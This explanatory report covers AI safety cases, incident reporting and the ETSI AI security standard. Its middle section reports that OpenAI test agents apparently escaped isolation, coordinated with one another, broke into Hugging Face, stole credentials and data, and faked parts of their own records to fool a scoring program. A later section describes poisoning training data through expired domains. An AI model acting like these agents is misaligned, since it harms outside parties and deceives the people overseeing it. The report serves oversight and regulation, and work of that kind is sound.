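A proportionate case gives the most space to the worst hazards. An AI developer might write ten pages on biological weapons and one paragraph on a risk that appears very unlikely after testing. An accessible case is one that the people who run the system can find and understand. Haddon-Cave also agreed with two York researchers that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where work remains. The first wording leads readers to ask which risks, and how the company controls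 them.

A safety case can be short and still give a regulator access to complete information. In a passage that Haddon-Cave quotes, Lord Cullen, a judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wrote in 2001 that a safety case need not contain the detailed analysis of every risk if it identifies the methods used and where to find the details. An AI developer could likewise write a few pages of argument and refer from each claim to the full test results. The references have to be exact so that an officer doesn't have to search 400 pages for a trial.

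"Home-grown" is the hardest principle to apply to AI. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the cases instead of the manufacturers, because the forces operated the aircraft and their people would die if it failed. An AI developer usually both builds the model and runs it. Its staff should write the case because they know the model best, but like BAE Systems, they have something to sell, so somebody else should decide whether to accept it.

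The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to *Piper 25*, the text of a 2013 speech by Haddon-Cave published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, now teaches the claim, argument and evidence structure through a worked example in its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, which also has a chapter on the pitfalls of the Nimrod case. The manual still uses the term "safety case", so the new name did not last.

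Keeping such documents short takes continual effort. ONR added an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings to its guide for inspectors, but the appendix didn't begin until page 27. In June 2026 ONR replaced that guide and a related one with a single new guide, in order to remove "unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail".

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it defines development broadly, from design and training to adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also applies the term "safety case" to both training and release. Covering training matters because a case written only for release comes too late for a model that causes harm during a test, as several did in the summer of 2026.

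The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, shows how to make this "inability argument" for cyberattacks. The argument doesn't depend on any safeguard, but it stops holding as models improve, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that inability arguments will not be enough in the long run. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly use one for cyberattacks by their best models.

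Developers then have to argue from safeguards, as in the invented tree. Such a case has more parts that can fail than an inability argument does, and some depend on what strangers do after release. A regulator should expect it to be longer and check more often whether it still holds.

The way a company words its commitment can influence the case it writes. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise, in a policy the company has since rewritten, to develop an "affirmative case" that would identify the most relevant risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explain "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". That wording assumes the mitigation succeeded, which makes it hard for a writer to report that it did not. It would have been better to promise to explain "whether, and how far, we have mitigated these risks".

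### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies because they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. The objection is especially strong when the writer's employer has already announced a release date.

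Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice. His answer is to make the writers look for ways in which the system may not be safe. He expects more from a better process than from new notations or tools. Developers can do at least some of this on the page, by recording evidence against each claim directly below the evidence for it. For claim 1 in the tree, that might be:

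> The results for participants who used AI every day are evidence against this finding. In this group, 31 of 60 (52%) succeeded with the model and 24 of 62 (39%) with internet search. The numbers were small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 30 percentage points, but practised users may get meaningful help.

An entry like this gives a sceptical reader somewhere to start. It also makes the company's conclusion more credible if the company then runs a larger trial with practised users. In the Nimrod case, BAE Systems' reports recorded H73 as open, but the people who signed them off had not read that far. Contrary evidence should therefore be next to the claim it casts doubt on and, if serious, on the first page.

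A second reply is to rely on independent review. The Nimrod case was independently reviewed, and QinetiQ's approval made matters worse because it put a respected name on an unfinished document. Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about railway audits, which checked whether companies had followed their safety cases but seldom whether the cases were any good. A reviewer should therefore state what it did: "We read the full report, reran the analysis of the trial and spent 40 hours looking for other ways to get help from the model. We did not examine claim 3." A reviewer that has not read the report can sign an approval without claiming much, but it would have to lie to write this statement.

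The developer can also state in advance what would make the case fail, as the EU Code requires in Model Reports. If the Nimrod case had named a ruptured hot-air duct as such a condition, the ministry would have had to reopen the case after the incident on XV227, almost two years before the fatal flight. But people write these conditions with the same biases as the rest of the case, and a team that thinks an aircraft is safe anyway may not think of the right one. Outside reviewers could also propose conditions, and the regulator could decide which ones the developer has to adopt.

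## Incident reports: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Developers write a safety case before anything has gone wrong and an incident report afterwards, often while they are still finding out what happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways to reach the internet and to send each other messages. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took login credentials, private data and source code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to discover that its agents were responsible.

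### Three accounts of the breach

Hugging Face was the first to publish. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also couldn't identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had also published a technical timeline by 28 July, when Willison (2026) noted it on his blog.

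OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another service, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

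On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, described what the agents had done and apparently wanted. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

| | Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's technical report | Independent investigation |
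|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The victim | The developer, with advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research |
| Published | 16 July, with a timeline later that month | 26 August | 26 August |
| Length | A blog post | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Access | Records of its own systems | Its own systems, models and staff | The agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts and nine OpenAI researchers, over six days on site |
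| Main finding | An autonomous AI agent carried out the attack | Two OpenAI models were involved, mainly an internal research model | About 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test |
| Not established | Who ran the agent and which model it used | Why staff did not stop the tests sooner | How training produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

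Neither August report explains why OpenAI let the tests continue. OpenAI describes warnings from May onwards. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the server, so it rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI's report ends with a table of nearly 70 dated events. Almost every entry records something the agents did, and the table leaves out the June alert and the decision not to stop.

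OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that it is still reviewing its processes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more directly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A case officer would learn more from a sentence like "On 27 June we traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue because..." The independent investigators could not supply the reason because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and response.

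### Turning transcripts into evidence

Wijk and colleagues had mostly qualitative evidence. The agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. The transcripts record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, and many run to millions of tokens (word fragments). No official could use this material directly. The investigators open their 91-page report with about three pages of findings and later answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand, so an official can look up the relevant question without reading the whole report.

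They also built a timeline, although OpenAI had given them only approximate start and end times for each transcript. They found moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Readers can therefore usually rely on the order of events, but they would need a better record to argue about who knew what in a particular minute.

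The investigators print counts beside quotations. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Either example alone would give a misleading picture of the group. The count shows that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in.

A count can also mislead readers who don't know what it is a share of. The roughly 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board during the week, but less than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. All these shares are correct, so a company that wanted to play down the breach could choose "less than 4%", and a critic could choose "over 90%".

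The figures also depend on the definition used. A classifier found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, but some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Wijk and colleagues give both figures and explain the difference in a footnote. The safer figure for officials is probably the number of completed acts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed clear evidence that the agent had successfully faked part of the record.

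The investigators used quotation marks for an agent's own words, curly brackets for paraphrases, and angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent meant. They paraphrased because OpenAI, for commercial reasons, allowed them only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Most incident reports won't need three kinds of marks, but a regulator should always be able to distinguish a model's own words from someone's interpretation of them.

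### Checking whether the evidence was complete

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had recorded this gap in their draft. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

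In the larger collection they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 random messages. They conclude that it covers the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. By the method in the section on NIST's draft practices, the 95% interval runs from just under 95% to almost 100%, so the claim is a good best estimate but slightly too confident. (The rows of their table add up to 101 messages, so they probably counted one twice.)

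The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their last visit, in mid-August, that agents had faked parts of their own records. A regulator that had accepted a draft from early August would have missed this. Any company that hands over selected records should therefore say how it selected them, and a regulator can check the selection against a random sample.

The weakest part of the method is that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless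 description. The investigators say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them. They had little choice but to use agents, because nobody could have read so much in six days. A second reading by another company's model would still have been a useful check.

The investigators are also open about their dependence on OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but they state on the first page that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. In a footnote, they say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would not have to make that compromise.

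### What the agents did and what they wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the attack as outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Early accounts of the agents' motives were therefore partly wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in late July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating and had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

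Hugging Face had a good record of what the agents did to its systems, but such a record can't show what the agents believed. The transcripts are better evidence of beliefs because they include written reasoning, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The investigators therefore report the sequence of actions and the agents' reasoning in separate sections, and label the motives "apparent".

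They had analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. The table supports the statement "Most agents apparently wanted to learn how the test was scored", but not a statement that the agents had no interest in stealing answers.

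A company filing a report in the first week could keep the two apart like this:

> We observed that agents used stolen credentials to read private data on Hugging Face's servers. We infer that they were probably looking for information that would help them pass the test. We have read 12 of their transcripts so far and may revise this inference.

Opinions about what the breach means for the world belong in a separate document from the incident report. One investigator wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the breach was "a major warning shot" and made clear that this was a personal view. Because that opinion was published separately, an official can use the 91-page report without appearing to endorse the opinion.

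### What the EU and California require

The EU and California both oblige developers to report some incidents, but they ask for very different amounts of information. Companies that follow the EU Code of Practice report serious incidents under its Commitment 9, and the European Commission published a template for such reports in November 2025. The deadline for the initial report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

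- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties

The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July. No public source seems to give the filing date.

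The Code lists nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two can follow later.

| Item | How hard it was to supply early in this case |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | The break-in ended on 13 July. The start could be the entry into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, the escape on 8 July or the first misuse of the internal server in spring. |
| Harm and victims | OpenAI knew the main victim on 20 July. It later reported that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. |
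| Chain of events | Very hard. The investigators were still revising their account in mid-August. |
| Model involved | Easy, if the company uses a fixed name for each model. |
| Material showing the model's involvement | Easy, because the two companies had matched credentials. |
| The company's response | Easy. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. |
| Recommended action for authorities | Hard until the company knows whether there are other victims. |
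| Root cause | Very hard. The independent investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. |
| Related patterns, including near misses | Hard, because the warnings went back to May and had reached different teams. |

The Code lets a company record that it doesn't yet have an item, and writers should do this rather than guess. A case officer can learn what is confirmed, what is still unknown and when to follow up from an entry like this: "Start date: not yet known. The earliest break-in we have confirmed was on 11 July. We are checking records back to May and will update this entry by 22 August." The staged deadlines also fit METR's advice, reported by The Decoder, that a narrow early investigation can supply the basic facts while a full one may take weeks or months.

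Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The form has only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

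The hardest item is the reason the incident qualifies. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt here. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report. The agents faked records, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool an automated scoring program rather than people.

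The timing makes this harder. Fifteen days after 20 July was 4 August, but the independent investigators didn't learn about the faked records until mid-August. A developer that decided on 4 August that it had nothing to report would need to reconsider when such evidence appeared, so it should write down why it decided not to report and what new fact would change that decision.

### The Commission's questions in November

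On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic the further questions described in the first section, because the incident reports it had received did not give it an overall picture. Commission vice-president Virkkunen told ECO that other companies had also had incidents.

The public documents suggest that separate reports are hard to combine when they don't share names for models or reference numbers for events. In July, OpenAI described the second model in the breach as a more capable pre-release model. In August it called the model an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues call it "HPIM", for "highly-persistent internal model". An officer has to work out that these are the same model. The two August reports also describe an agent sharing Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and the investigators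 count two. They may be describing the same message, but neither report gives the event a reference number that the other could cite.

Company statements also changed over the summer. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that incidents involving UK AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate. Dubach has no objection to such corrections if they are dated. A version number would also help a regulator tell whether a newspaper is describing a new incident or relying on an old account of a known one.

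A one-page record at the front of every report could have supplied most of what the AI Office lacked. Here is one for the Hugging Face breach, with invented incident numbers, model code, filing dates and totals:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | 2026-02, the same in all later reports |
| Version | 2, dated 21 August |
| Linked incident | 2026-03: agents broke into our own systems on 19 July |
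| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol (on the market); R7 (internal research model) |
| Stage | Internal testing |
| Outside parties affected | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and an account holder at another service |
| Affected parties in the EU | Not yet known; we will answer by 4 September |
| How we found out | Our own alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Serious incidents this year | 3, of which 1 is unresolved |

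The final row would have shown how many incidents there were, but only if every company counted them the same way. In one campaign, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, a Modal customer's system and an account at another service, which could be counted as one incident or three. The Code also lets a company put several similar incidents into one report, so the number of reports doesn't reliably indicate the number of incidents. The AI Office could set a rule, such as counting each connected campaign as one incident and counting the organisations affected separately.

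"In Europe" also needs a definition, because it could refer to the location of the victim's registered office, the servers or the people whose data the agents took. OpenAI's table of events mentions Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions but doesn't include their locations. The office could ask for all three locations to avoid an argument about which one counts.

The categories should be few and easy to apply. One should be the stage at which the incident happened (training, testing, internal use or public release), because that affects which rules cover it. Another should list every model involved. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company that listed only the main model would leave out the one that customers could use. Reports should also record how the company found out. If many companies learned of incidents from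 the victim or the news, that would suggest their monitoring is weak.

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI could not have filed a correct report because it did not know that the attackers were its own agents. The two companies made the connection through matching credentials and an account name. Regulators could do the same if victims also filed reports with such technical details and one office held both sets of reports. The office would have to keep these details confidential because other attackers could use some of them.

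Virkkunen also said that several American states were already investigating, but did not name them. Their investigators will probably ask OpenAI for many of the same facts. A shared incident number would at least let them check whether the company gave each authority the same account.

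## ETSI's AI security standard: from research finding to testable requirement

Standards bodies can turn lessons from many incidents and experiments into rules for a whole market, but only if somebody rewrites those lessons as requirements that an assessor can check. ETSI did this for known weaknesses of AI systems in EN 304 223, its European Standard on AI security. The text began as a British draft code, and the public record shows most of the steps from that draft to the standard.

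### From research to standard

In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, published guidelines for secure AI development with its US counterpart and other agencies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used them as the basis for a code of practice and commissioned four studies to inform it:

- DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, lists weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life. It also describes 23 attacks, some of them only demonstrations.
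- Garraghan (2024), in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, reviewed the advice that companies and governments had already published.
- Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* covers more than 415 publications.
- IFF Research, a survey firm, asked 350 UK businesses how they approached AI and its security.

These studies showed DSIT what might go wrong, but not which weaknesses mattered most. The risk assessment declined to rank them, saying that a ranking would be subjective and that it had found no literature to base one on. That was honest, but it didn't help standards writers, who have to decide which measures to make compulsory.

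The draft code appeared in the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* in May 2024. DSIT first planned to take comments for eight weeks and then allowed twelve, as the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024) shows. It received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported a voluntary code that would become a global standard. The rest of the history is mostly a matter of dates:

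| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | The UK publishes its voluntary Code, with an implementation guide |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI announces a technical specification based on the Code, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | The draft European Standard goes through ETSI's approval procedure |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 15 January 2026 | ETSI announces the new standard |
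| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard |

An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard needs the approval of national standards bodies. EN 304 223 received that approval, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The current version is V2.1.1, dated December 2025. Articles such as CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* (2026) give the date of the January announcement, so an author who relies on them may cite the wrong year.

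ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), follows the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) almost word for word. In Slovenia, the public could comment on the European draft until 30 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). By then the wording had been nearly fixed for ten months. Outsiders had their best chance to change the text in the summer of 2024, before it reached a standards body.

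### What became of one finding

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. NCSC has pointed to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) as showing that attackers could poison extremely large models through a very small part of their data.

The attack takes advantage of how developers share image datasets. A dataset is often just a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can decide what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. One of the datasets had about 400 million images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

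They proposed that whoever compiles the list should also publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so a developer can check whether an image has changed since the list was compiled.

The British draft and the later texts deal with public training data in different ways:

| Version | What developers have to do |
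|---|---|
| Draft code, May 2024 | Validate, with those who control the data, that it "will not compromise the integrity of their security protocols" |
| Code, January 2025 | Document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include the source and the date and time |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same, in provisions 5.2.4-2 and 5.2.4-2.1 |

The later wording is much easier to check, because an assessor can ask to see the record. The record is also useful after an attack. If a domain changed hands on 3 March, the developer can look up whether it downloaded the images before or after that date.

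But the duty to check the data before training disappeared, along with a recommendation to keep monitoring the sources. A developer who has documented every address meets both provisions even if the dataset contains 40,000 poisoned images. The standard's stated reason for relying on records is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Comparing hashes could reveal some of it earlier.

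EN 304 223 requires hashes for model components. In the draft code, hashes were one item in a list of things that "should" be documented. After comments, DSIT made releasing them a separate requirement for any component that others receive. A case in the risk assessment suggests why this matters. Researchers altered a language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could have downloaded it. A hash helps in such a case only if users get it from the original developer, because an attacker can publish an altered model with a matching hash. The provision doesn't specify where developers should publish the hash.

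Readers can't trace provision 5.2.4-2 to an experiment through its references. The standard lists references for each principle, not each provision, and the five for this principle are guidance from bodies such as NCSC and Cisco. The lists derive from Garraghan's review, which DSIT used to show where the Code overlapped with other publications, not to justify individual provisions. The provision closely matches Carlini and colleagues' attack, but the drafters may have had other sources. DSIT's own account is also hard to follow, because the new provision is numbered 7.3 there and 8.2 in the published Code.

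The provision also omits the cost of the attack and the share of data it needs. These facts don't belong in a requirement, but the implementation guide could have included them so that a committee revising the provision in five years could find out what it was for and whether the danger still existed.

### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for drafting international standards, gives four ordinary verbs fixed meanings. ETSI's drafting rules use the same verbs.

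| Verb | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | Requirement | The developer shall record the address of each file. |
| Should | Recommendation | The developer should record who compiled the list. |
| May | Permission | The developer may encrypt the record. |
| Can | Possibility or ability | An attacker can buy an expired domain. |

A company can ignore a "should" and still claim to follow the standard. Researchers often write "must" when they mean "shall", but ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct quotations. ISO and IEC reserve it for obligations that come from outside the standard, such as the law.

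These differences are easy to miss. The UK government defined "may" to mean that something is possible, and wrote that developers "may" share a log of changes to their prompts. EN 304 223 uses "can" instead, which fits that definition but no longer gives permission.

ETSI (2025) described its technical specification as 13 principles with 72 trackable items. The European Standard also has 72 provisions, 49 of which contain at least one "shall", but only three of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring do. For instance, developers must test a model before releasing it, but the standard only recommends using independent testers.

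Under the Directives, a requirement must also be objectively verifiable, so that two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same answer. This excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and claims about a product's lifetime that no test can confirm reasonably quickly. A requirement that a model "shall remain safe throughout its use" would fail for both reasons.

Some provisions in EN 304 223 fail this test. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No system withstands every attack, and the provision doesn't specify which ones a system must withstand. Provision 5.2.4-2.1, on records of training data, uses the phrase "should include at a minimum", but "should" marks a recommendation, which can't set a minimum.

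Some provisions became harder to verify during the consultation. The draft code required organisations to review their security training at least every six months. DSIT removed all fixed periods to avoid being too prescriptive, and the text now calls for training that is "regularly reviewed". Small companies may welcome the flexibility, but an assessor can't easily fail a company that reviews its training only every three years.

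### Turning a finding into a requirement

Suppose a researcher wants to restore the missing check on training data. A first attempt might be:

> Developers shall take adequate steps to protect public training data from poisoning.

A committee that followed the Directives would have to reject this sentence because it doesn't define "adequate" or specify what an assessor should examine. The researcher can improve it by settling five points in turn.

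1. **Scope.** The attack works when a developer downloads files from a list of web addresses. It does not apply to a company's own photographs, so the requirement shouldn't either.
2. **Condition.** A developer can compare hashes only if the list includes them. The requirement therefore applies only to such lists.
3. **Criterion.** The hash of every file used for training has to match the one on the list. The developer leaves out any file that doesn't match.
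4. **Test method.** The assessor alters some files in a copy of the dataset and runs the developer's check on it. The check has to catch them all.
5. **Record.** The developer keeps the address, the download time and both hashes for each file.

Planting altered files is a more practical test than looking for poisoned ones in a random sample, because the assessor knows exactly which files the check should find. If an attacker controls 0.01% of the files, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one of them, by the same calculation as for the random samples in a Model Report. The assessor would need about 30,000 files for a 95% chance, and would then have to recognise a poisoned image on sight.

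The full text could read:

> (a) A developer that downloads training files from a list giving each file's web address and SHA-256 hash shall compute the same type of hash for every downloaded file and shall not train a model on any file whose hash differs from the listed one. (b) The developer shall record each file's web address, download date and time, listed hash and computed hash, and shall keep the record for as long as it offers a model trained on the files. To test compliance, the assessor alters 100 randomly chosen files in a copy of the dataset and runs the developer's check on the copy. The check passes if it rejects all 100. The assessor then compares the record with the list of files used for training.

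SHA-256 is a widely used method of computing hashes. Naming the method matters because two developers using different methods would get different hashes for the same file.

The requirement doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned when somebody compiled the list, and a developer could avoid it by choosing a list without hashes. The researcher could add a recommendation to prefer lists with hashes. Making that preference mandatory with "shall" would be stronger, but it might rule out many existing datasets.

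Committee members will probably also object that websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, which changes the hash, so developers would lose harmless files. The researcher should measure what share of files would be lost this way before the meeting. Most developers could accept losing 2%, but if the loss is 40%, the criterion needs to change.

### Submitting a comment

Researchers usually take part in ISO and IEC work by joining the national committee that follows the subject, often representing an employer or association. Many national bodies also accept public comments while a draft is open for enquiry. At ETSI, a researcher can take part through a member organization, such as a university.

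ISO and IEC collect comments in a form with one row for each point. A comment on the next revision of EN 304 223 could use the same fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 5.2.4, after provision 5.2.4-2.1 |
| Type of comment | Technical |
| Comment and justification | The address and date of a download do not show whether a file has changed since somebody compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of the images in a large dataset for $60. Comparing hashes would detect this. |
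| Proposed change | Insert a new provision 5.2.4-2.2: "Where a developer downloads training files from a list..." |

The other types are "general" and "editorial". A proposal to change "should include at a minimum" to "shall include at a minimum" would need its own row so that the committee could accept one change and reject the other. The committee records its decision in the final column.

Researchers are most likely to leave the proposed change blank. A committee may have hundreds of rows to settle in a few meetings. If a row says only "This provision doesn't deal with expired domains", somebody has to volunteer to write the text and the members have to meet again to discuss it, so it is much easier to note the comment and move on. If the researcher proposes wording, members who disagree can at least cross out the words they dislike.

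DSIT's consultation suggests the same, although it was not run by a standards committee. A few respondents proposed wording on how to design AI systems, and DSIT made it a new provision, now 5.1.2-2. That provision is one of the vague ones quoted above, so supplying text helps a comment succeed whether or not the text is good. Requests for more detail were among the most common comments, but DSIT answered them with a separate implementation guide instead of adding sub-provisions to the Code. It justified this partly by writing that a majority found the existing detail sufficient, although the figure was 45%, with 32% disagreeing and the rest unsure.

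Cost figures would also make a comment stand out. Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about financial implications, 62% expected some, but DSIT found that very few supplied data.

Committees decide by consensus, which in ISO and IEC means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This isn't unanimity, so one company can't block a provision just by disliking it, though several large developers together probably can. A researcher who has talked to those developers beforehand will know which words they can't accept, and may be able to give up a detail, such as how long to keep the record, to save the rest of the provision.

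### Commenting before the formal process

The United States has tried to let outsiders contribute earlier in the standards process. In March 2025 NIST announced its "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards committee. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) is an extended outline for one of them.

NIST accepted comments on the outline in any form, including marked-up documents, bulleted lists and letters, and organisations could host sessions to give their views orally. Above all, it wanted to know whether its templates balanced detail and flexibility, and which parts should be required, recommended or informative. A researcher who has studied poisoned data could have answered by email, without joining any organisation. NIST asked for comments on the outline by 17 October 2025 so that it could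 consider them for the first full draft, but offered to consider later comments for subsequent versions.

The finished draft goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If both the committee and the subcommittee take it up, the normal procedure begins, and NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body. A provision that members of the public got into the zero draft can therefore be removed later, when most of them are no longer taking part. They would still have had an advantage, because the committee needs a reason to remove existing text.

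NIST also left out documentation of whole AI systems, although many people had asked for it, because researchers had studied it less. This limit is sensible, but it means that authors who want a standard on a new subject may first have to produce more research and some working examples.

### Standards for the AI Act

EN 304 223 applies to AI in general and is voluntary. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard is therefore not presumed to meet the AI Act, although it could offer its records as evidence.

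CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to provide that presumption, including one on cybersecurity. These standards apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not to the general-purpose models that the EU Code of Practice covers. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public enquiry until October 2025.

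A researcher with a finding about data poisoning has good reason to follow this work, because the Act names data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems may need measures against. The researcher could send the text drafted above to both bodies, but the exact wording would matter more in the CEN-CENELEC standard because of the presumption of conformity.

### When tests age faster than standards

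The text of EN 304 223 took more than 28 months to go from the first draft of the British code to the deadline for national adoption. That is fairly quick for a standard, but methods of attacking and testing AI systems can change several times in that period.

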